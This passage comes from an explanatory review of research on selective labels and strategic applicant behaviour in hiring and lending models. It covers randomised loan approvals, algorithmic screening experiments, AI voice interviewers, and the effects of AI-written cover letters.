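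The third approach relied on the firm having assigned applications to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Suppose two such recruiters each get 1,000 similar applications. The lenient one interviews 60 people, of whom the firm hires 6, and the strict one interviews 40, of whom the firm hires 4. The 20 extra interviews lead to 2 extra hires, so the firm hires 10% of the people who get an interview only if they draw a lenient recruiter. Researchers can calculate this rate separately for people with high and low model scores to see whether the model could have helped with borderline cases.

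| Borderline applicants | Yield | Black or Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|
| High score, supervised model | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Low score, supervised model | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| High score, exploring model | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Low score, exploring model | 6.3% | 6.9% |

Li and colleagues read these figures as support for their main results, and the figures all point that way, but most of the differences could be due to chance. The gaps in yield are only 2 to 3 percentage points, with standard errors about as large, and the exploring model's higher Black and Hispanic share is similarly uncertain. Only the supervised model's lower share is clearly distinguishable from no difference. The test is also less demanding than the main comparison, because it counts any score above the median as "high", while the main comparison concerns roughly the top 5% of applicants.

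There is good evidence that the models ranked applicants better than the recruiters did, but much weaker evidence for a yield near 30%.

### What the recruiters may have known

Reweighting would exaggerate the models' yields if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons that the data leave out. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the firm's software reduced each application to a standard set of fields and recruiters generally did not see cover letters. Recruiters did see some details that the models lacked, such as the name of an applicant's university and not just its rank and region.

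Because applicants were randomly assigned to recruiters, it is possible to test whether recruiters used such details to pick out strong candidates. If they did, strict recruiters, who interview only their favourites, should have had higher yields than lenient ones. Their yields were, if anything, slightly lower. A model trained only on lenient recruiters' interviewees also accurately predicted the results of strict recruiters' interviews. These results are reassuring about borderline applicants but less informative about people whom even the most lenient recruiter would have rejected. A model that chooses very different candidates will pick some of those people.

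Reweighting also works only if everyone the models chose had some chance of actually being interviewed. Li and colleagues report that none of the estimated chances were near zero. But they trained their models on samples in which half the people had the outcome being predicted, whereas recruiters interviewed only about 5% of applicants. Unless they rescaled the estimates, many of the true chances were far smaller than the estimated ones, and a few interviewees could represent a great many applicants.

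The leniency calculation also requires monotonicity, which means that lenient recruiters would interview everyone strict ones would, plus some more. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how badly the method can go wrong without it, using an example in which judges decide whether people were negligent. Each judge hears 1,000 cases, and 600 of the people really were negligent. The most accurate judge finds 570 of the negligent people and 20 of the careful ones liable. The least accurate finds 330 negligent people and 180 careful ones liable. The accurate judge therefore finds 240 more negligent people liable and 160 fewer careful ones, a net difference of 80. A researcher who treated those 80 as the borderline cases would divide 240 by 80 and calculate that 300% of them were negligent. A researcher who could see who was negligent would notice the impossible figure, but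 one who saw only later outcomes might publish a wrong answer that looked plausible.

Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting how likely a strict recruiter and a lenient one were to pass each applicant. The correlation between the two predictions was 0.69, so the recruiters' tastes were broadly similar but not identical. The results also met an easier, average version of the requirement, because a lenient recruiter improved an applicant's chances in every demographic group they examined.

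### The firm's own decisions as the label

These yields measure whether the firm hired applicants, not how well they would have done the job, so the models would have learned any prejudice the interviewers had. Li and colleagues accept this and present their results as a test of whether models can improve decisions by the firm's own standards.

A hire requires the candidate to accept an offer, so the analysis was repeated with job offers as the label. The pattern was the same. The supervised model cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews to below 2%, the exploring model raised it to about 15%, and the candidates selected by either model received offers at a higher rate than those selected by the recruiters. This rules out that the models were merely finding people who would accept, but an offer still reflects the firm's judgement.

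The other check used performance after hiring, for which the firm had little data. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a performance rating, and the analyses covered 180 people with ratings and 233 with promotion records. People whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get the top rating. People with higher scores from the exploring model had more promotions, but not clearly better ratings. The supervised model's scores had no clear relation to either. These results don't suggest that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired to find better workers. But everyone in the sample had already impressed both a recruiter and a hiring team, and the ratings came from the same firm.

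### Few new outcomes to learn from

The study was also meant to show how the models change as they retrain, and the old records limit this part most. A model that selected an applicant could learn her outcome only if the recruiters had also interviewed her. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates when recruiters interviewed only 5. With 5 outcomes instead of 50, its estimates for theatre graduates remain uncertain, so it keeps giving them a large bonus. If those 5 were also unusually good, it overestimates the rest. The experiment could therefore overstate how long a real exploring model would keep favouring unfamiliar applicants.

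The 2,275 interviews were spread over about 400 rounds, so each model chose fewer than six people per round on average, and recruiters had interviewed only some of them. Li and colleagues found no evidence that either model learned anything over the 16 months. The Black and Hispanic share of the exploring model's choices did not fall, and the two models' yields had converged by the end, although the estimates were too noisy to establish a trend. The large difference in whom the models chose therefore reflects the bonus more than anything the exploring model learned from it.

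A simulation tested how the models learn, using the real applicants but invented outcomes. In it, Black applicants' chance of being hired if interviewed rose steadily through 2018, reaching 100% by December. The exploring model responded quickly and switched almost entirely to Black candidates. The supervised model took much longer to catch up because it selected so few of them for interviews. When the simulation instead raised the chance for white or Asian applicants, the supervised model learned much faster because it was already selecting many people from those groups.

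This supports a milder version of the trap in the ten-loan example, in which a model that still interviews a few members of a group can correct its mistake about them, but slowly. When the simulation instead made Black or Hispanic applicants weaker, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it chose, keeping only a few so that it could go on learning.

### Applicants who could not respond

Everyone in the records had applied to a firm with human recruiters, so no reanalysis of this data can show how applicants would react to either model. An exploring model rewards unusual features, and applicants who learned of this might add rare qualifications or describe ordinary ones in unusual terms. The model would then use interview slots on people who only looked unfamiliar. More people from neglected groups might also apply if they heard the firm was interviewing people like them.

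Li and colleagues point out that a firm exploring alone may find strong candidates whom its rivals overlook, but if its rivals all responded by exploring too, the firms would compete to hire the same people.

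## Field experiments that randomise acceptance or interviewing

Anyone who reanalyses old applications has to assume something about the people the recruiters turned away. An experiment can replace that assumption with a result. If a lender or employer chooses at random among a group of applicants, those it accepts and those it rejects differ only by chance, even in things nobody recorded, such as the quality of a cover letter.

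Random assignment helps with selective labels only if it changes who gets the loan or the interview. The lender or employer then sees outcomes for people it would usually have refused. Some well-known hiring trials randomise how an interview takes place. These trials compare two ways of interviewing fairly, but with either one the employer never learns how the people it rejects would have worked out.

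### Loans approved by lot

The main test in lending is *Fighting Sampling Bias*, by Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues. They used records from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. The researchers also had 39,579 applications that it accepted normally and 18,047 that it rejected, with 2,409 features for each. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

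Of the loans accepted in the ordinary way, 39% went bad. In the random sample, 66% did. Monedo's scoring was therefore picking out better borrowers than chance would, but anyone who judged its applicants by its customers would have badly underestimated the risk. The lender had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the true figure was 30% and the random sample came from the same pool, about 78% of the people it refused would have gone bad and 22% would have repaid. (The research file can't supply the acceptance rate, because it holds more than twice as many accepted applications as rejected ones. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, that mix would give a bad rate of only 58%.)

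Lending to a random sample was expensive because about 1,300 of the 1,967 borrowers fell into arrears. *Fighting Sampling Bias* estimates that the sample would have lost about $158,000, assuming an average loan of $375, interest of about 17%, and a loss of half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. Few lenders have paid for such data, and the paper names only one earlier group of researchers, led by Banasik and Crook, who had anything similar.

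### Checking a model and training one

The researchers first measured how much a lender would misjudge its model's accuracy if it tested the model only on accepted borrowers. They trained a model on some of the accepted loans, estimated its accuracy in several ways, and compared each estimate with the model's actual accuracy on the random sample.

| How the lender checks its model | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in the bad rate |
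|---|---|---|
| Ignores rejected applicants | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Reweights accepted applicants | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Bayesian method | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Ignoring rejected applicants made the model look better than it was. An error of 0.123 is enough to make a respectable AUC of 0.80 look like an outstanding 0.92. Reweighting did not help with AUC, probably because the lender never accepts some kinds of applicant.

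The Bayesian method includes rejected applicants when it evaluates a new model, using the scores that the old model gave them. If the old model estimated someone's chance of default at 70%, the method labels her a defaulter in about 70% of many random draws. It calculates the new model's accuracy in each draw and averages the results. Suppose a new model would accept 100 people. The lender accepted 60 of them in the past, and 12 defaulted. It rejected the other 40, whose average chance of default was 45% based on their old scores, so the method counts about 18 of them as defaulters. The lender would expect a default rate of 20% if it looked only at the 60 people it accepted, but the Bayesian estimate for all 100 is 30%.

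The overestimate also varies between models, so it can lead a lender to choose the wrong one. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, had already tested this on the same random sample of loans. They ranked a set of models by AUC on accepted borrowers and again by AUC on the random sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so a lender that chose the model with the highest AUC on accepted borrowers would have done about as well choosing at random.

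The other experiment in *Fighting Sampling Bias* tested reject inference. The researchers' own version, bias-aware self-learning, first drops the rejected applicants who least resemble accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who most resemble them, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the applicants with the most confident predictions, marking more of them bad than good. The lender adds these applicants to the training data and trains its main model on it, and the process repeats until the Bayesian check shows no further gain.

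| How the lender trains its model | AUC on the random sample | Bad rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every rejected applicant bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Ignores rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Reweights accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method would have prevented about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Five of the nine corrections the researchers tried did worse overall than ignoring the rejected applicants.

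They conclude that lenders have more to gain from better checking than from reject inference. Part of the reason is that reject inference needs correct labels for individual applicants. Every wrong label adds an error to the training data, and the applicants whose outcomes would be most informative are the hardest to label. Checking the overall bad rate requires only roughly the right number of defaults, so mistakes about individuals tend to cancel. The check also affects a larger decision, because a lender that underestimates its bad rate may set the cutoff in the wrong place and lend to thousands of people it should have refused, whereas reject inference only reorders some applicants near the cutoff.

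On the assumed loan terms, bias-aware self-learning was worth an extra $2.97 per loan and Bayesian checking an extra $29.27. The second figure applies to a lender that uses the check to choose its acceptance rate. It is doubtful because the paper elsewhere puts the largest possible gain at 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. On either estimate, checking is worth several times as much as self-learning. These results come from one lender with a very high default rate, and a bank that refuses few people would have less to correct.

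The researchers used Monedo's random loans only to test models, not to train them. Because the lender's records could not show the effects of repeated retraining, they also simulated a population of applicants and a lender that retrained its model 500 times on the borrowers it had accepted. The model improved as data accumulated, but it never performed as well as one trained on every applicant's outcome. Averaged over 100 runs, the bad rate among the people it accepted was 6 percentage points higher, and bias-aware self-learning removed about a quarter of that gap. Evaluating the model only on accepted borrowers was even less accurate than it had been with the real loans, giving an expected bad rate of 1% when the true rate was 21%. The simulated applicants never changed in response to the lender, so the simulation captures only the effect of selective labels.

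### An algorithm that overruled recruiters at random

Employers risk less than lenders when they experiment, because a badly chosen candidate wastes an interview rather than a loan. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers and had already trained an algorithm to predict which applicants would pass its interviews. The company randomly let the algorithm's choices override those of experienced human screeners, so it interviewed some people whom the screeners would have rejected. The interviews were double-blind.

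Candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than candidates chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and 12% less likely to show signs of having competing offers. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. They more often lacked a referral, experience or a degree from an elite college, and their advantage was partly in soft skills such as leadership, which many people would expect a human to judge better.

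Surprisingly, among the candidates the algorithm liked, those a screener also liked did worse than those the screener did not like. Cowgill attributes this to screeners giving the wrong weight to a few facts on the résumé, and found no group of candidates for whom human judgement was the better guide. This bears on the main doubt about the reanalysis by Li and colleagues, who had to assume that recruiters had no good hidden reasons for rejecting the people their models preferred. The company Cowgill studied interviewed such people, and they did well. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the size of Li and colleagues' estimates, because the company and the jobs were different.

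### Why inconsistent recruiters make better training data

The algorithm learned from the decisions of the same kind of screeners it later outperformed. Cowgill attributes this result to the screeners' inconsistency. In his model, a recruiter chooses which of two candidates to interview. She prefers one type of candidate for reasons unrelated to quality, but her mood, the weather or a sports result sometimes leads her to choose the other. Those choices produce outcomes for people she would normally reject, much as deliberate exploration would.

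For example, suppose that 60% of the disfavoured type and 50% of the favoured type would pass the interview. The recruiter values a successful interview at 1, and her prejudice takes 0.3 off the value of interviewing the disfavoured candidate. She interviews that candidate only when a random swing in the candidate's favour exceeds 0.3 − (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2. The table shows 1,000 such choices by recruiters whose swings follow a bell curve.

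| Size of random swings (standard deviation) | Disfavoured candidates interviewed | Offers to disfavoured type | Offers to favoured type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 14 | 489 |
| 0.3 | 252 | 151 | 374 |
| 3 | 473 | 284 | 263 |

In Cowgill's model, the training data record only whether each candidate received an offer, so a candidate who was never interviewed looks the same as one who failed the interview. An algorithm that simply learned which type gets more offers would choose correctly only if it were trained on data from the last recruiter, who picks almost at random. Cowgill therefore describes the conditions for removing bias completely as extreme, and expects algorithms to reduce it instead.

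If the company also recorded who had been interviewed, all three files would show pass rates of about 60% and 50%. But the first recruiter's 60% would be based on only 23 interviews, with a standard error of 10 points. Inconsistency helps here too, because it produces more interviews to count. The theory also implies that when companies pay experts to label training data, the data may be worse if the experts are too consistent, as Cowgill (2019) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*.

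The experiment gives this account some support, because the algorithm's largest gains came from candidates whom screeners seldom chose but judged inconsistently. But Cowgill did not randomise how consistent the screeners were, so these candidates may have differed in other ways. He also notes that human moods are an inefficient way to explore, since the variation they cause is not concentrated on the applicants the company knows least about.

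### Human and AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest of the hiring trials, which randomised who interviewed applicants. The trial took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomised the 67,056 eligible ones. It assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let 13,396 choose between them. The agent followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

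| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

AI interviews raised offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of these increases. In a survey, 48% of the recruiters predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and only 13% predicted that they would raise it.

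The AI interviews led to more hires, who were about as likely to stay for a month as those hired after human interviews. The paper's counts imply that about 82% of the people who started work stayed that long in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes people who started work after an AI interview as 6% more likely to stay for 30 days, but in the paper that figure is for people who accepted an offer, many of whom never started. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of the paper, also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. A month is a short test in an industry where, by some estimates, 60% of workers leave each year.

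Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers to better information. The AI covered an average of 6.8 of the guide's 14 topics, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, and its interviews had more of the back-and-forth that predicted an offer in human interviews. Zhao and Wei warn that a fluent interview can reward a way of talking unrelated to the job, but this matters less for jobs answering customers' calls.

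Two other differences could have contributed. Recruiters broke off about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant seemed not to meet a requirement, while the AI broke off about 7%, so more of the AI's applicants may have reached the test. Recruiters also judged the people they had interviewed, whereas after an AI interview a recruiter who had not spoken to the applicant made the decision. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher marks, 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90, but relied less on those marks and more on the language test. No group in the trial had one recruiter interview and another decide, so some of the gain could have come from separating those jobs rather than from the AI.

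The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company, with the title of Chief AI Economist.

### What an applicant's choice of interviewer reveals

Among applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could call at any time, including straight after the invitation. Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower than those who chose a human on tests of language (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and reasoning (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100). These differences mostly became statistically insignificant when Jabarian and Henkel compared choosers with people assigned to the same kind of interviewer and controlled for other characteristics.

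Even a weak signal is of some use to an employer that sees thousands of applicants. In *Choice as Signal*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the trial's data to model what would happen if recruiters took the choice into account. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the three cases they compared with assigning interviewers at random:

| | Employer | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
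|---|---|---|---|
| Employer ignores the choice | Loses | Gain as a group | Gain as a group |
| Employer uses it and applicants don't know | Gains | Gain | Lose |
| Employer uses it and applicants know | Gains slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

In the first case, applicants pick the interviewer who will show them at their best, and the employer hires more people, including more poor matches. In the second, the employer corrects for this. In the third, applicants choose with the correction in mind, and most of the employer's gain disappears. The third case is an equilibrium, in which neither side has a reason to change, so it resembles a performatively stable model. Jabarian and Reshidi calculated this equilibrium but did not observe it. The trial could not have shown it, because recruiters could not see whether the roughly three quarters of applicants interviewed remotely had chosen their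 interviewer or been assigned one.

### Interviews recorded for a machine

The applicants in the Philippines mostly accepted the AI, and only about 5% of its interviews ended because the person refused to talk to it. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a trial led from Monash University, found much more resistance to a different format, in which applicants record answers to set questions and nobody responds. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They asked 667 applicants only to click a link to confirm their interest, invited 94 to a live video interview, and invited 2,535 to record their answers.

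In the first group, 85% continued, compared with 68% in the live group and 40% in the recorded group. The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of interview. That gap is 28 points, but the estimate is imprecise because the live group was small. Strong candidates also left. Among applicants with CV scores in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link, 71% attended a live interview and 44% recorded one. Telling people that an AI, rather than a person, would assess the recording lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be chance. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and that employers invited more applicants to them, which would mean more competition.

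Men and women were equally likely to click the link, but men were 5 percentage points more likely to complete a recorded interview. An employer using this format would therefore have fewer women in its next set of training data, even before it rejected anyone. The experiment directly measured applicant withdrawal, one of the ways a system changes its own data.

Professional recruiters and the interview platform's AI each rated the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI read only the transcripts, and the platform had trained it on more than 125,000 earlier interviews, each rated by two or three experts. It rated women about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and Black and Hispanic applicants higher by a similar amount. If shortlists had been based on its scores, the share of women on them would have been over 10 percentage points higher.

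Avery and colleagues then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found 835 of the 1,019. They recorded whether each person had a new job or role, had moved out of unemployment, or held a senior position. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting these outcomes as the recruiters' scores. This method gets around selective labels because it can also track the careers of applicants whom the employer rejected.

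However, those careers depend on other employers' decisions. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the same interview platform. If some applicants later interviewed through it elsewhere, its scores could have helped decide who got those jobs. The AI would then be predicting outcomes it had helped cause, an advantage the recruiters' scores did not have. The outcomes are also a weak measure of how well anyone worked.

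### Whether any trial retrained a model

None of the four trials reports results for a selection model retrained on the data that the trial produced.

| Trial | What chance decided | Model involved |
|---|---|---|
| *Fighting Sampling Bias* | Which loans Monedo approved | Trained on ordinary loans, with retraining only in simulation |
| Cowgill | When the algorithm overruled a screener | Trained before the experiment |
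| Jabarian and Henkel | Who conducted the interview | None that selected, as recruiters decided |
| Avery and colleagues | The format of the interview | An existing commercial scorer |

On Cowgill's theory, a model that clearly beat the human screeners could still be followed by a worse one. If the company in Cowgill's experiment handed all of its screening to the algorithm, the new file would contain more interviews of people without referrals or elite degrees, and the next model could learn more about them. But the file would no longer include interviews that came from the screeners' inconsistency. If the algorithm wrongly gave some kind of applicant a low score, no screener would interview one of them by chance, so there would be no interviews to correct the mistake.

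The voice trial suggests that consistency in interviewing is harmless. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) argue that the AI's main advantage is that it interviews everyone in much the same way, which removes noise from the information about each applicant. That noise only hides how good someone is. Variation in whom the company accepts produces new outcomes, and the trial preserved that variation because recruiters still made the decisions and their offer rates differed widely.

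An experiment on the feedback loop itself would randomly assign applicants to two versions of a system. One version would retrain only on the people it accepts, and the other would also retrain on a few applicants accepted at random. After several rounds, the lender would compare the two versions on a new random sample. Each round would take at least three months under Monedo's definition of a bad loan. The lender would also need the outcomes of roughly 8,900 accepted loans under each version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference were as small as the one between ignoring rejected applicants and using the best reject inference (23.9% against 22.1%).

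## Experiments on how applicants change their behaviour

A lender that approves some loans at random learns who repays, but not how applicants will behave once they know what its decision rule rewards. To find that out, researchers have to vary what the rule rewards, what people know about it or which tools they can use, and then record what people do. The strategic classification game instead assumes that applicants respond optimally.

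### A credit app that made no loans

Lenders in Kenya already offer "digital credit" loans through apps that score people on phone data such as calls and texts. Around 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had one of these loans outstanding. Some borrowers have learned to exploit the apps. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in one day.

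The researchers built an app that collected data and scored people much as digital lending apps do, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash instead. In the main part of the experiment, it predicted a characteristic such as income from a week of phone use, and paid people more the higher the prediction. The payments were about as large as a typical digital loan, but nobody had to pay them back, so the experiment has no data on repayment. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so people who changed their phone use to earn more were gaming the prediction rule.

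Before testing any predictions, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour is to change. They offered randomly chosen payments for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, and compared people's phone use with their use in weeks without an incentive. Their model assumes that each additional action takes more effort than the last. Someone who earns β per action therefore stops when the next one is no longer worth it:

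change in weekly actions = β/c

Here c is the manipulation cost, which is low for behaviours that are easy to change.

| Behaviour | Manipulation cost (c) | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| People who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The estimates for single behaviours are rough. In the raw data, each extra cent paid per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. But chance is very unlikely to explain the response across all the behaviours together.

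People also differed in how easily they could game the rule. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier on average, so most of the variation came from things the researchers had not recorded.

### What disclosure cost

The researchers then compared two kinds of scoring rule. They built the ordinary kind with LASSO, a standard method that selects a few useful features and assumes that people will not change their behaviour. For the manipulation-aware kind, they used the measured costs to choose weights that would be accurate after people had responded to the rule. The ordinary rule for income deducted about 0.4 cents for every text sent and added 0.6 cents for every call made. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction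 for sent texts to 0.1 cents, with a similar deduction for evening texts, which are slightly harder to change.

Some participants knew only that they would earn more if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Others saw the formula, which the app explained in plain language, with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different amounts of calling and texting (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix to a later version of the paper). The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

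| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. If a lender switched to the aware rule at the moment of disclosure, its error would rise by 9%, from $3.78 to $4.13. The aware rule did 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden. The gap between the two disclosed rules across all the characteristics is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gap for income alone could be.

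All four errors are large relative to the payments, which averaged less than $4, because the app's predictions were poor to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. A lender with a more accurate model could lose more accuracy when applicants change their behaviour.

When people had to guess the formula, their behaviour moved in the direction that lowered their pay in 61% of the researchers' estimates, although many of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. When people could see the formula, their behaviour moved in the direction that raised their pay in 75% of the estimates. Keeping the formula secret therefore protected the ordinary rule, but a lender can't count on secrecy if a determined borrower can work out the formula with a few SIM cards.

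Lenders often combine secrecy with retraining. Björkegren and colleagues used the costs they had measured to simulate retraining. Ordinary retraining brought accuracy close to that of the aware rule after about four rounds, but accuracy then fell. The decline was small for income, but the rule for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

In another simulation, with an invented population, retraining kept alternating between rules and never settled on one. Each rule had a squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it, but once people responded, the error was between 1,100 and 8,400 in the rounds the paper reports. The aware rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

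To build a scoring rule that accounts for applicants changing their behaviour, a lender would first need to know how hard each behaviour is to change. It could measure this by varying its scoring at random and seeing how applicants respond. It could ask people to guess instead, but the guesses of 171 people had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measurements from Kenya.

### Describing oneself to an AI

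Job applicants rarely see the formula used to assess them, and may know only that an AI will do it. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that this knowledge alone changes how people describe themselves. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human. The table shows four of the comparisons, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher scores are more analytical.

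| Setting | People | AI assessor | Human assessor | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for an event-planning job | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| The same people facing each assessor in turn | 390 | 6.00 | 5.52 | 0.41 |

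The freelancers were real applicants, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the hiring platform. In the other three comparisons, participants had nothing to gain from making a good impression.

Another study combined random assignment with a real reward. It asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, for a chance to join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to between 10, if all four were at the top, and 26, if all four were at the bottom. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for those who expected a person, a statistically clear but small effect.

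The likely cause is participants' belief that an AI would favour analytical over intuitive qualities much more than a human would. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the difference in behaviour between AI and human assessment disappeared. Telling applicants that an AI would assess the early stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the difference but did not remove it.

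People also present themselves as more analytical to human assessors, but the effect is smaller than with an AI. The average score was 5.42 for people who described themselves with no assessor in mind, 5.60 for those facing a human and 5.85 for those facing an AI. An employer that switched from human to AI assessment, and trained its first model on answers written for humans, would therefore tend to overestimate how analytical its new applicants were.

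Goergen and colleagues also calculated that 27% of participants would get the job only under AI assessment if an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6. They chose that cutoff themselves, though other cutoffs gave similar patterns. The figure probably overstates the effect on most employers. When people answer the same questions twice, days apart, some will cross any cutoff by chance. An employer with a fixed number of places would also have to raise its cutoff as scores rose, so it would choose different people only if some applicants adjusted more than others. There is some evidence of this in the representative sample, where the effect was stronger among younger people.

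### How a cover letter loses its value

Applicants can also have software write their cover letters, which makes the letters less useful to employers. Suppose a tailored letter raises a freelance programmer's chance of winning an $80 job by 5 percentage points, making it worth $4. A skilled programmer understands the job quickly and can tailor a letter with $2 worth of effort. A weaker one would need $6 worth, so he sends a standard letter. The employer can tell the two apart by their letters, even though tailoring doesn't improve the work. Once software can tailor letters for free, both programmers send one and the employer can no longer tell them apart. Economists call a letter tailored by hand a costly signal, following a 1973 paper by Michael Spence.

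Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, a website where programmers bid for small coding jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, from 0 to 18, and click records to measure how long the applicant spent on the proposal. The table's later figures for tailoring and time come from applications made after late March 2024.

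| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Cut in bid worth as much as one standard deviation of tailoring | $26 | $15 |

The last row shows how much employers valued tailoring. The scores had also spread out, so the value of a single point fell further, from about $9 to $3.

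Before ChatGPT's release, freelancers whose proposals scored higher for tailoring were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Afterwards, the scores no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less time to write.

A selection system trained on the older applications would have learned to favour tailoring and kept favouring it after tailoring stopped predicting good work. This fits the theory's definition of gaming, because the same features now go with different outcomes. However, the evidence on job completion covers only the people employers hired, and employers were changing whom they hired at the same time, so selective labels could account for part of the change.

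### Measured and simulated effects

Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate whether worse programmers got the jobs, which their measurements do not show. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from the model, so that employers saw only bids and facts such as ratings. In this simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%.

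Employers in the simulation lost their best guide to workers' ability, and the remaining facts about each worker explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to need higher pay, so competition on price alone favoured less able ones. But the simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, whereas real employers still gave some weight to tailoring in 2024. It also leaves out steps employers might take to replace that information, such as setting a test. The 19% and 14% are therefore better read as the effect of making proposals completely uninformative than as an estimate of ChatGPT's actual effect.

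Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured the effect of a cover-letter tool that Freelancer.com launched without warning in April 2023. The tool wrote a letter from the job description, and only workers on certain paid plans could use it. They compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Access raised the tailoring of letters to the job by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a reply from the employer by 5%, but this result did not hold up in their robustness checks.

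The tool had a clearer effect on how employers read letters. After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the link between tailoring and replies weakened even for letters written without it, by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, a month before the launch. The market-wide figures compare all letters before and after the launch, with no unaffected group, so they cannot separate the tool's effect from the general spread of AI writing.

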